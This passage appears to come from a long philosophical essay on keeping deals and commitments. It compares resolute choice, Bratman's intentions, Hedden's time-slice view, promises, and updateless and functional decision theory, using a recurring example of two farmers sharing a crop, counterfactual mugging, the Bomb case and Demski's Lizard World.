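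If she waits and makes the bets with the bonus, she gets $1 more than the ticket would pay, whatever happens. But she can foresee that once the coin has landed, the chance of black or yellow will be unknown and she will bet on red. That is worse than the ticket, so she takes the ticket and gives up a sure $1. A resolute agent waits and bets as she planned.

Jaffray asks why the later self should go along with this. Game theorists would expect each self to do what suits her at the time, and earlier selves to allow for it. But successive selves share many interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, so they should find it easier to cooperate than two farmers would.

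This works well for the hitchhiker, whose later self pays $1,000 and is alive because his earlier self could count on him. The lucky farmer's later self is worse off, since she ends up with 7.07 and would have had 10 with no arrangement. The self who gains is the one who would have found an empty barn, and she never came into existence. The farmer can still be resolute by simply obeying her earlier self, which Jaffray allows as one kind of resolute choice, but then mutual benefit no longer explains why she should.

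Resolute choice can also be impractical, because an agent who can't improve her plan one situation at a time may have to compare every possible plan. With ten yes-or-no observations before a single yes-or-no decision, there are 2 to the power of 1,024 plans. A more basic complaint, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Gauthier and McClennen both conclude that you should drink the toxin, which many philosophers find so absurd that they count it against the theories.

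### Intentions that hold by default

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives earlier decisions a more modest role. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) describes a diner who wants to work in the evenings, so she makes it her policy to have only one glass of wine. But at each dinner, she would rather have a second glass just this once.

Bratman thinks settled intentions should be fairly stable, because people have little time to think and because they and others make further plans that depend on what they have decided. So it is usually sensible not to reconsider, and even a person who does reconsider should presume in favour of her earlier decision. But he doesn't treat the decision as an additional reason, since people could then create reasons out of nothing by deciding. A clear present preference normally overrides the presumption, and he calls ignoring such a preference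 "policy worship".

The diner has a reason to keep her policy because she knows how she will feel later. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes divide Bratman's requirement into two parts: she will be glad in the end if she sticks to her resolution, and she will regret it if she doesn't. An agent who cares about her life as a whole can treat this as a reason to disregard what she wants at the moment.

The toxin drinker meets neither condition. She will be ill for nothing if she drinks, and rich and well if she doesn't, so Levy counts Bratman as sympathetic to Kavka. The hitchhiker who keeps his money and the lucky farmer who keeps her crop won't regret it either, as long as they care only about their own safety and income. Bratman's condition suits people whose tastes change temporarily, and the hitchhiker's and farmer's tastes don't.

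The presumption has more force when the agent has no clear preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, who must either obey God or spare his son Isaac. Suppose neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. Abraham might reasonably set out for the mountain and then just as reasonably turn back at its foot, having destroyed his son's trust for nothing. If he gives his plans some weight, he won't do this. A farmer might likewise keep a deal if she couldn't decide whether it was still worth keeping, or if she never stopped to reconsider, but the lucky farmer has a full barn and clearly prefers not to keep hers.

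### Only the present moment

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) holds that what a person ought to do depends only on her present state of mind, so a past decision does not count in itself. If you give a friend with a headache pills that you have good reason to think are painkillers, you do what you should from your own perspective, even if the pills are rat poison.

This affects what Hedden counts as an option. An option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and her present beliefs and desires must settle what her options are. Hedden concludes that her options are just the decisions she can make now. The lucky farmer can decide to share her crop or decide to keep it. She can't now choose the whole sequence that began with a handshake before the harvest, so it makes no sense to call that sequence rational or irrational. If so, neither Gauthier's complaint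 that maximisers do badly over time nor a diachronic Dutch book shows that an agent is irrational. The drawback is that a loss the agent could foresee no longer shows that anything is wrong with her if it results from several decisions.

On Hedden's view, an agreement can still affect what the farmer should do, because her memory of it is part of her present state of mind. If she wants to keep her word, or believes that she has a reason to, that counts. Suppose that another farmer falsely remembers making the same deal and is otherwise in the same state of mind. Hedden's view implies that both should make the same decision. This seems right but incomplete, because only the farmer who made the deal owes her neighbour half a crop.

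### What a promise adds

A person can drop her own intention whenever she likes, but a promise gives someone else a say. In *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, de Kenessey argues that promising is part of deciding together what to do, as when two campers decide that one of them will build the fire. On this view, to promise is to propose a joint decision that "I will do this", which takes effect unless the other person successfully objects. Reversing a joint decision then takes both people. This would explain why only the person who received a promise can release the speaker from it, and why a promise doesn't count if he got it by coercion or deceit.

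It also helps to explain why promising yourself to drink the toxin doesn't work. Kavka says that such a promise would help only if you were one of the odd people who take pride in never releasing themselves from promises they make to themselves. Levy adds that a promise made to yourself in order to get rich creates at most an obligation to look after your own interests, and once you have the money, you do that better by not drinking the toxin.

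The farmers' deal has a second party, and a neighbour with an empty barn is unlikely to release the lucky farmer from it. The neighbour's claim doesn't depend on whether the deal turned out well for the lucky farmer, so it covers the case that fails Gauthier's test. The two approaches also disagree about a captive who gets free by sincerely promising his kidnapper a ransom. By Gauthier's test he should pay, because he is still better off than if he had promised nothing. De Kenessey's account doesn't require him to keep the promise, since it was made under coercion.

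One could represent the promise as a utility, k, that the lucky farmer loses by breaking her word, so that she shares if k is more than 2.93. This has the same effect as leaving an ox with the miller, except that she loses nothing as long as she keeps the deal. But if one chooses the size of k after seeing what she does, one can make any act maximise her utility. Gauthier dismisses changes to the payoffs as a "dodge", because they don't show what someone who doesn't mind breaking her word should do.

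But some people do hate breaking their word, and a fixed k has testable consequences. If k is 3, the farmer shares a crop of 100 but keeps one of 110, because sharing the larger crop would leave her 3.07 worse off. She keeps her promise even to a neighbour who couldn't have predicted that she would, and she feels no loss if he lets her off. Robert Nozick's idea of symbolic utility is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who refuses one extra helping of food because it stands for overeating in general. A farmer might likewise see withholding one gift as standing for a life of cheating. Either feeling would protect the deal if her neighbour could tell she had it, but she can't adopt it just because it would be useful.

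Even so, assigning a utility to keeping a promise doesn't quite capture what the promise does, because a large enough crop will always outweigh it. De Kenessey argues that once two people have decided together that one of them will do something, she should no longer treat not doing it as an option. Hedden notes that expected utility theory needs a list of options as well as probabilities and utilities, and on de Kenessey's account a promise shortens this list. On Hedden's own account it can't, since the farmer is still able to decide to keep her crop. The reason for her to ignore that option is that she owes half the crop to her neighbour. That may well be true, but it is a moral reason, and it won't persuade a farmer who cares only about her income.

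## How does an agent that judges whole policies keep its deals?

Even a lucky farmer who cares only about her income would share her crop if she followed a rule like Meacham's cohesive decision theory, under which an agent judges whole strategies by her initial beliefs. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, developed a very similar idea, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009 while looking for a procedure that a machine could follow. One of the puzzles that motivated UDT involves a coin.

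### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a being called Omega who predicts people perfectly and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10. (These amounts come from *Understanding Trust* by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025). Nesov used $100 and $10,000.)

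Before the toss, the two policies are worth

pay: 1/2 × (−10) + 1/2 × 100 = 45

refuse: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0 = 0

But you know that the coin has landed heads, so you can't get the $100 any more, and paying makes you $10 poorer. You also had no chance to bind yourself, because you first heard of the game after the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

The lucky farmer is in much the same position, with the harvest in place of the coin and her neighbour's forecast in place of Omega's. But she agreed to her deal, whereas nobody agreed to anything in the mugging, so a reason to pay there can't come from a promise.

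Nesov's readers disagreed about whether to pay. One suggested imagining that the coin had landed tails and Omega had told you that you missed the prize because you would have refused to pay. You would then wish you were someone who pays, and being such a person means paying when Omega asks. Another reader replied that the coin has already landed, so it is too late to talk of equal chances.

A third reader suggested a more familiar version. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 of his own money on a ticket for you, with an even chance of winning $10,000. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Some people who agreed that you owe Bob the money wondered whether you owe Omega too. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you would not have repaid him for a losing ticket.

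Another worry was that you might meet a predictor that rewards refusal. Suppose a being called No-mega gives $100 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega, and you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A payer expects $45 × (1 − p) and a refuser expects $100 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. Whether to pay therefore depends on how likely you thought you were to meet each predictor before you met one.

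A wiki entry also called *Counterfactual Mugging* distinguishes this case from the hitchhiker's. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because he would pay, so he benefits from his own policy. The person who pays Omega gets nothing, and the benefit goes to the person she would have been if the coin had landed tails. The lucky farmer is in the same position, which is why she failed Gauthier's test and the hitchhiker passed it.

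A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma removes this feature. Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, and then gives you $100 if you would have paid had it landed the other way.

| Policy | After heads | After tails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always pay | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Pay only after heads | −10 | 100 | 45 |
| Pay only after tails | 100 | −10 | 45 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

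An updateful agent sees how the coin landed and notices that paying now can't affect her reward, so she refuses after either result and gets nothing. An agent who always pays is $90 better off whichever way the coin lands. This second agent can prefer her policy to never paying even if she doesn't care about people she might have been.

### From single actions to whole policies

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, takes the point of view of a machine's decision algorithm. The algorithm takes all the machine's memories and sense data as input and returns an output. Dai treats the world as a large program that runs this algorithm at certain points. An accurate forecast of the algorithm always matches the algorithm's output, so if the algorithm returns "pay" after heads, this also settles what Omega predicts after tails. The machine adds up the results in both branches, with a weight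 of 1/2 for each.

The machine never sets the probability of tails to zero and rescales the rest. This usually makes no difference, because the machine can ignore any possible world in which nothing depends on its output for its present input. Dai gives the example of a machine that is scored on how accurately it states the probability that each ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. After one red ball has been drawn, the best policy is to say 4/9, as a machine that updated would.

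Demski and colleagues write Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, as a rule for choosing an action after an observation o:

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E_P[U | π*(o) = a]

E_P[U | …] is the expected utility under the prior P, supposing "I do a if I observe o". This supposition leaves open whether the agent ever observes o. In the mugging, the expected utility under this rule is 45 for paying and 0 for refusing. An updateful agent also supposes that she has observed o, so her expected utility is −10 for paying and 0 for refusing.

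In 2010 Dai noticed that an agent following this rule can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a red button and a green one. The agent presses one of them. An experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules on both turns.

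Green is clearly the better choice. But because the experimenter tells the agent which turn it is, the two turns count as different observations, and UDT 1.0 chooses for each one separately. Suppose that on the second turn the agent gives probability r to having pressed red on the first. Then pressing green is worth 10 × (1 − r) and pressing red is worth 5 × r, so it presses red if r is above 2/3. If it thinks the same way on the first turn, it ends up with $5. (If it couldn't tell the turns apart, it would be choosing for both at once and would press green.)

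Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π with the highest E_P[U | π* = π]

Green–green is worth $10, red–red $5 and the two mixed policies nothing, so the agent presses green twice. McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that the main calculation doesn't depend on any observation. Once the agent has found the best policy, it only has to look up what the policy prescribes for whatever it observes.

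The same problem can arise in deals. Suppose the farmer grows wheat in some years and barley in others, and her neighbour will make a deal only with someone who would share either crop. If she follows UDT 1.0 and is fairly sure she would keep a good barley crop for herself, she sees little point in sharing her wheat. If she follows UDT 1.1, she compares sharing both crops with sharing neither, and shares both.

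### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares give a related theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which starts from a different idea of what depends on a choice. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both compute 6288 + 1048 will show 7336. Neither affects the other, but both results depend on the same sum. Likewise, an agent's action and an accurate forecast of it both depend on the agent's decision rule. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. An FDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision rule and everything that depends on that output.

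These agents don't treat every correlation this way. In a well-known example, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on how anyone decides. To support the distinction, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that before Newcomb's predictor made his forecast, a causal decision theorist would gladly commit to taking one box, but she would see no use in committing not to smoke.

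MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two ideas within FDT. One is updatelessness, which means choosing a policy without conditioning on what one has observed. The other is counting what follows logically from one's decision rule as well as what it physically causes. A decision theory can include either idea without the other, which gives six theories.

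| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential, updateful | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateful | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Functional, updateful | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | One box | One box | Defect |
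| Functional, updateless (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The column for transparent boxes applies to the hitchhiker, since leaving a visible $1,000 behind is the same problem as paying the driver. All three updateless agents leave it, and all three updateful agents take it. So the hitchhiker must be updateless to keep his deal, but he doesn't need a new idea of dependence. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent who would leave the $1,000 when the other box is full expects $990,010, while one who would take both boxes expects about $11,000.

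Logical dependence matters more when an agent plays against a copy of itself. It is also the hardest part of functional decision theory (FDT) to make precise. An FDT agent has to ask what would follow if its rule gave an output that it doesn't give, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with causal decision theory. They consider it a technical problem, since mathematicians can reason about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

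Another difficulty, according to MacDermott and colleagues, is that nobody can yet say how an agent could find out about logical dependence, even in principle. They suggest that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it requires only ordinary correlations and the two theories seem to disagree only in cases that may not be well defined. The farmer has less to work out than the general theory requires, because she only needs to know how her neighbour's forecast varies with what she would do, and people often have some idea of that.

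The relation between FDT and UDT is fairly loose, because neither has a complete formal definition. Dai intended his theory to be evidential, though MacDermott and colleagues think he and the inventors of FDT probably have the same kind of dependence in mind. For simplicity, Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a way of choosing single actions, like UDT 1.0. They say they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, like UDT 1.1, but the two versions don't differ on the problems in their paper.

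### What the agent does with news

Despite its name, an updateless agent can respond to what it learns. The researcher Martín Soto has described such agents, partly in caricature, as scared of information. Yudkowsky objected that they never need to remain ignorant of anything, and that they learn by reacting to news in the way their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that an updateless agent lets its actions depend on what it learns wherever its prior favours this.

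If the lucky farmer is updateless, she believes that her barn is full when she looks into it. She turns down the merchant who offers 30 for the crop, because selling at that price would leave her worse off after a good harvest and gain her nothing after a bad one. For the same reason, the bookmaker can't take money from her as he could from the farmer who kept her old beliefs. A small bet made after seeing the crop affects only what happens after a good harvest, so she bets as if the probability of a good crop were 1. She treats her neighbour's half differently because his side of the deal depends on what she does with it.

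According to Demski and colleagues, an updateless agent acts exactly like an updateful one when its choice has a negligible effect both on the probabilities of its observations and on what happens in cases where it observes something else. The walker's choice about her umbrella meets both conditions.

They also show how an updateless agent might use some of its evidence in a deal and ignore the rest. Suppose that Omega's coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and that he tosses it a few times to let you estimate the bias before the toss that counts. In one version, Omega asks what you would do after the evidence you actually saw. If h is your new probability of heads, paying is the better policy when

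(1 − h) × 100 > h × 10

which means that h is below 10/11. Ten practice tosses that all land heads raise h to 11/12, so you should then refuse.

In another version, Omega considers all the evidence you might have seen. After tails, he gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. In this version you should pay even after ten heads in a row, because being willing to pay after that evidence also raises your chance of getting the $100 when the practice tosses go differently. Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent should update on a piece of information exactly when Omega does.

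### Is such an agent still Bayesian?

Let P(w) be the prior probability of a possible world w, and U(w, π) the agent's utility there if it follows policy π. UDT 1.1 selects the policy with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

One can describe an updateless farmer as using two sets of probabilities. She uses her posterior to recognise which situation she is in, and her prior to decide which policy to follow there. On this description, she wants the same things as an ordinary farmer but doesn't choose her actions by her latest beliefs.

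We can also describe her as fully updated but with unusual concerns: she knows that her crop is good, but still cares how she would have fared if it had failed, in proportion to how likely failure was before she learned this. V(π) is then her utility. It doesn't depend on which world is actual, so learning that her crop is good doesn't change which policy she prefers. We can't tell from her behaviour which description is correct, because the prior probabilities and the utilities enter the sum only as products.

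Dai's post is closer to the second description, since it uses the probabilities over world-programs to represent the machine's preferences. Demski and colleagues similarly liken UDT to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of all her possible selves.

On the first description, the farmer keeps her ordinary wants but gives up the rule that an agent should act on its posterior. On the second, she is fully Bayesian, since she conditionalises and then maximises expected utility, but she no longer cares only about the income she actually gets. A farmer who does care only about that income may not see why she should change.

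People usually defend that rule by saying that following it also gives the best policy in advance. That isn't true of a deal, so they need another reason to apply the rule here. Hedden's reason is that what a person ought to do depends only on her present state of mind.

### Would the agent rewrite itself?

A causal decision theorist that could rewrite its own code would stop following causal decision theory, at least when dealing with people who forecast its behavior after the rewrite. Demski and colleagues ask whether an updateless agent would have any reason to change itself. They say a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time.

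In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to take certain actions after certain other observations. Every self-modifying action has a harmless double that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot can use a soldering iron on its own circuits or only pretend to. For any policy π, they construct an effective policy, eff(π), by replacing each self-modifying action with its double and writing the forced actions directly into the policy. Under eff(π), the robot behaves the same way without changing itself.

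They also need an assumption they call Policy Fairness: if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then π₁ and π₂ have the same expected utility. In other words, the world responds to what the agent does, not to how it comes to do it.

To prove this, let π be any policy that involves self-modification. Since eff(π) involves none, applying eff to it changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. So for every policy that involves self-modification, another does equally well without it. Since UDT 1.1 picks a policy with the highest expected utility, it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

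If the stranded machine follows UDT 1.1, it gains nothing by rewriting itself before the driver inspects its code, because it would pay her anyway. If the assumptions hold, the other party also has some assurance that an updateless machine won't rewrite itself to get out of the deal.

Policy Fairness rules out a driver who rescues only machines written in a certain programming language. Without some such assumption, the theorem would be false, because an agent could do worse simply for staying as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent takes whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The theory would do very well if a predictor rewarded only the agents who followed it, but that would be no argument for it. They consider Newcomb's predictor fair because she responds to the agent's choice, regardless of how the agent reached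 it.

Demski and colleagues aren't very satisfied with the theorem. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. No powerful agent could work like this in practice, since it would need to choose a response to every possible observation in advance.

They find UDT 1.0 more realistic, and prove that it too never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has no coordination problems like the one with the buttons. But this proof comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good in order to show that it will trust them. A third theorem avoids that assumption. It lets the agent know its decision procedure without knowing what it will decide, but each self-modification can change only one response. The agent must also be able to estimate how good its later choice will be, which they compare to knowing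 how good your next chess move is before you have found it.

### The Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which FDT recommends a dreadful choice. In one retelling, you are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box either is empty or contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death.

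A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box unless he expected you to take that box even after seeing a bomb inside, in which case he left it empty. He was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. You look in the box and see a bomb.

Suppose that the cleaning is as bad as losing $100 and that death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as it was for the hitchhiker. Before the prediction, the policies have expected costs of

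take the left-hand box: 1,000,000 / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸ dollars

take the right-hand box if there is a bomb in the other: almost exactly 100 dollars

Taking the left-hand box is the better policy unless death is about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. So FDT and UDT 1.1 both recommend taking it, even though you can see the bomb and know that it will kill you.

MacAskill regards this as decisive against FDT. The predictor is dead, nobody else exists, and you could save your life by vacuuming for an afternoon. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, called the recommendation insane. His objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* also applies when no lives are at stake, as in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes because doing so guarantees $1,000 more, even though people who irrationally take one usually leave much richer.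 In his view, a disposition can make people richer without making it rational to act on it.

Defenders of FDT reply that MacAskill's story describes only the one case in which the policy fails. Among a trillion trillion people who would take the left-hand box, about one burns to death and the others avoid the cleaning. Almost everyone with the other policy has to clean. Defenders also point out that the hitchhiker's problem has a similar structure. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions that change with the details a story makes vivid, and the bomb is a vivid detail in this one.

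A weaker reply is that anyone who saw the bomb should think it more likely that she was mad, or wrong about the predictor, than that he had made such a rare mistake. That is true in real life, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the case stipulates what she believes. Some defenders also suggest that the person who burns is saving countless other versions of herself from the cleaning. Critics answer that she has no reason to think these versions exist.

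Comparing the Bomb with the hitchhiker's problem doesn't settle the matter, because only the hitchhiker benefits from his own policy. He was rescued because he would pay, while the person facing the bomb gets nothing from her policy, since the predictor was wrong about her. Gauthier's test separates the two cases, so one can consistently pay the driver and take the glitter. But by the same test, the lucky farmer should keep her crop. Her loss would be tiny by comparison, but she too would be giving something up for a policy whose benefits went to someone she might have been.

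Someone who wants her to share but would not take the bomb could appeal instead to her promise, which gives the neighbour a claim on half her crop, whereas the dead predictor has no claim on anyone's life.

### Commitment instead of rational choice

A 2026 proposal is meant to keep FDT's recommendations without calling them rational. Nearly everyone agrees that a person should sometimes commit herself in advance if she can. She might therefore make one general commitment now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. On this reading, FDT and UDT are attempts to work out what that commitment covers, and ordinary decision theory still determines which acts are rational. The person facing the bomb acts irrationally by taking the left-hand box, but she takes it because of a commitment that was rational to make.

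This resembles Parfit's view that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. It has the advantage of not requiring anyone to believe that a choice can change the past or help people who don't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't accept the division, because they want to reserve the word "rational" for ways of deciding that the best theory endorses. They also find it odd to believe that another theory is correct while hoping that a beloved daughter will follow FDT.

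A more serious question is whether a person can make such a commitment just by thinking. The proposal compares it to deciding to get up early, which often works even when one doesn't feel like it in the morning. But someone who gets up early usually still has a reason to be up, unlike Kavka's toxin drinker. If Kavka is right about him, many people can't make this commitment either. Whether someone could keep to it with a real bomb in front of her is a question for psychology. A designer could build the policy into a machine, which would then not need to commit itself by thinking.

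The two readings also differ about a farmer who first hears of the idea when her barn is already full. Under UDT, she should share if that was the best policy by her prior, however recently she learned of the theory. If she instead judges the general commitment by what it will do for her from now on, she will want it to cover later harvests but not this one. Her neighbour has already made the forecast, and including this harvest would lose her 2.93.

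## What if the deal rests on a mistaken starting belief?

An updateless farmer shares because sharing was the best policy by the probabilities she started with. So far those probabilities have been right. Suppose instead that her field drains much better than her neighbour's, so her crop fails in only one year out of ten. Without the deal she could expect 0.9 × 10 = 9, and with it she gets 7.07. The deal was bad for her from the start, as it is whenever her chance of failure is below about 29%. But if she thought her chance of failure was even when she settled her policy, she may still have to hand over half her crop.

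An updateful agent can recover from this sort of mistake by learning. An updateless agent can also learn about the drainage, but it changes its behaviour in response only where its prior favours doing so, and here the prior is wrong.

### The same toss every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) extends counterfactual mugging over time. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100, explaining that if it had landed the other way, he would have given you $10,000 if he predicted that you would pay. You pay. The next week he asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. In the third week he explains that he will come every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, he would have brought you $10,000 in every week in which he predicted that you would pay.

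By the prior, each week's payment is worth

1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = 4,950

and this is as true in the 500th week as in the first. (Demski assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to you, and that you discount later weeks so that the total stays finite.) So an updateless agent never stops paying. After ten years it has handed over about $52,000, and it has known since the first day which way the coin fell.

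If the coin were tossed again every week, then after 100 weeks an agent who always paid would have lost $100 about 50 times and won $10,000 about 50 times, leaving it roughly $495,000 ahead. It could see from its bank balance that the policy was good, whereas with a single toss it will never see any of the benefit.

Demski expects many people to feel like fools by the hundredth week, but some of the essay's readers didn't. One commenter would keep paying if Omega used a coin, but probably not if it used a digit of π. Another pointed out that Omega might as well come once and ask for a recurring payment. That seems right, because the example is one large mugging paid in instalments, so anyone who thinks a single payment is rational needs a further reason to object to the later ones. Demski came to think that the example mainly persuades people who already agree with him, and that his other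 example is better.

### Lizard World

Suppose that your prior gives a 50% chance to your living on Earth and a 50% chance to your living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is the one an updateful agent would follow. You are on Earth, and Omega asks for $100, just once. If the lizards' reward is worth R, the two policies are worth

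pay: 1/2 × 4,950 = 2,475

refuse: 1/2 × R

so refusing is better if R is above 4,950. An updateless agent with this prior will refuse, although it can see that it is on Earth.

The same prior would prevent the farmers' deal, even though neither farmer has ever seen the lizards. The lizards reward farmers who would keep a good crop, because that is what an updateful farmer does. The deal adds 2.07 to the first farmer's expected utility on Earth, so any larger reward makes keeping the crop the better policy. Her neighbour foresees this and refuses to deal with her.

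Nobody would give Lizard World a 50% chance, but a smaller chance of a larger reward has the same effect. If the chance is one in a million, the reward has to be worth about $5 billion. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world. The usual example is Solomonoff's prior, which covers every pattern that a computer program could generate and favours those that short programs can generate. Such a prior includes many strange worlds. An updateful agent would dismiss Lizard World almost entirely after looking out of the window. An updateless agent also looks and believes what it sees, but it still gives Lizard World its full prior weight when it chooses a policy.

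The usual claim that UDT pays Omega tacitly assumes that the probabilities in the story are the agent's whole prior. A real agent would have had to learn that it was in such a story, and its prior would contain many other things that might count against paying.

One commenter replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have this problem too. An agent might never eat apples because it is convinced that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward those who abstain in the next. Demski agrees, but thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents. An updateful agent can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, and its designers can correct its estimates of what various acts are worth. Neither remedy changes the prior probability, which is all that counts for UDT.

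Another commenter suggested that for every world that rewards a policy there may be one that punishes it, so that the two cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case. He still doubts that everything cancels, and for his argument to hold, the difference between the rewards and punishments only has to outweigh what is at stake on Earth.

The theorem that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself doesn't help with a mistaken prior, because it compares policies using that same prior. An agent with lizards in its prior therefore sees no advantage in a version of itself whose prior leaves them out.

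Demski first proposes a delay, which he calls "eventual learning". At time t, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. For example, an agent that always chooses by its beliefs from a year ago pays Omega for about a year, at a total cost of $5,200, and then stops. It also stops caring about lizards a year after it first looks out of the window.

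With this delay, the hitchhiker would pay the driver, because he reaches the cash machine on the same day. The lucky farmer would share her crop in the week of the harvest. But if an insurer learned that a house was fireproof, and a claim for some other loss came due thirty years later, he would no longer be choosing by the beliefs he held when he signed. The delay also brings back some dynamic inconsistency, since in the first week the agent would like to bind itself to keep its deals for longer. Demski doesn't insist that rationality requires eventual learning, and the definition doesn't settle how long the delay should be, so even an agent with no delay would satisfy it.

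### Steadiness against information

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that every agent faces this kind of trade-off. For each piece of information, an agent can choose whether to let its later actions depend on it. Using the information lets the agent adapt to its circumstances, but someone who foresees how it will adapt may exploit this. If the agent ignores the information, others can rely on it, but it will sometimes do something foolish that the information would have prevented.

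The lucky farmer knew that only her neighbour was forecasting what she would do, so she could let her harvest affect her dealings with the merchant but not with her neighbour. An agent that understands less about the people around it has to guess which information is safe to use.

Soto agrees with Yudkowsky that an updateless agent needn't avoid news, but says its earlier self must still judge which reactions to the news are wise, and that this judgment will depend on its prior. It doesn't help to learn everything first and then decide what to use, because either that decision depends on what the agent has learned, which other people may be able to exploit, or the agent has in effect decided beforehand.

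An agent can also be updateless about some things and updateful about others. Soto expects any sensible agent to be a mixture, but finds no general rule for choosing the mixture. An agent could try to account for its own ignorance in its prior by giving some probability to the world being more complicated than it thinks. A contributor to *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* agrees that this helps, but argues that a prior has to end somewhere, long before the agent knows enough to commit to anything permanently.

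Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything whenever the odds favour them. Such a gambler has the highest expected wealth, but a more cautious one usually lasts longer. However, people who exploit an updateful agent's willingness to adapt may take most of what it has. Soto doesn't know which danger is greater.

### Obeying an ignorant earlier self

Some critics doubt that an agent should want to agree with its earlier self. The hitchhiker in the desert already knows nearly everything that matters about his choice in town, so once there he can rely on his earlier judgment. But UDT leaves open how early the earlier self should be. If somebody might have forecast the agent's behaviour before building it, the argument for updatelessness seems to apply even to a time before the agent existed, when it had learned nothing about the world. Following the policy that looked best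 at that point could magnify any mistakes in the agent's prior.

One could start from the agent's beliefs at a later time, when it had learned the basic facts about its world. But it could perhaps have made its commitments then in the ordinary way, without a new decision theory. The best reply is that an agent can't think of every useful commitment at once, and UDT lets it follow the ones it would have made given time to think.

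The criticism is strongest for mathematical beliefs. In the standard Bayesian model, an agent gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start. It would never pay Omega in a deal that depends on a digit of π, because it would already be certain of the digit. Real agents have to work out mathematical truths. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops a version of Bayesianism in which an agent can be ignorant of logical facts and learn them. If a prior can be wrong about mathematics, an updateless agent may keep acting on the error.

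Suppose the first farmer correctly gives her crop a 20% chance of failing, but thinks that the deal's value to her, the square root of 50, is 9. Going without a deal is worth 8 to her, so she signs. Later she realizes that the root is about 7.07 and the deal was never worth having. If she were updateless about arithmetic as well as harvests, she might still have to choose her policy as though the root were 9, which seems hard to justify.

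But a deal can also require someone to ignore a mathematical discovery. Suppose that two farmers don't know which of them owns a well, because the answer depends on a long calculation from the surveyor's measurements. They agree to share the water whoever turns out to own it. When the surveyor finishes the calculation, the owner learns that the well is hers and that the result could never have been different. The deal still requires her to share the water, as her neighbour was ready to do when neither of them knew the answer.

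One of Demski's commenters thinks an agent should stick to its prior about physics but learn about logic. That would let the farmer act on corrected arithmetic, but it would also let the owner of the well out of the deal. A commenter on another essay, *Open-minded updatelessness*, questions how distinct logical and physical evidence are.

### Is anything better than the agent's own prior?

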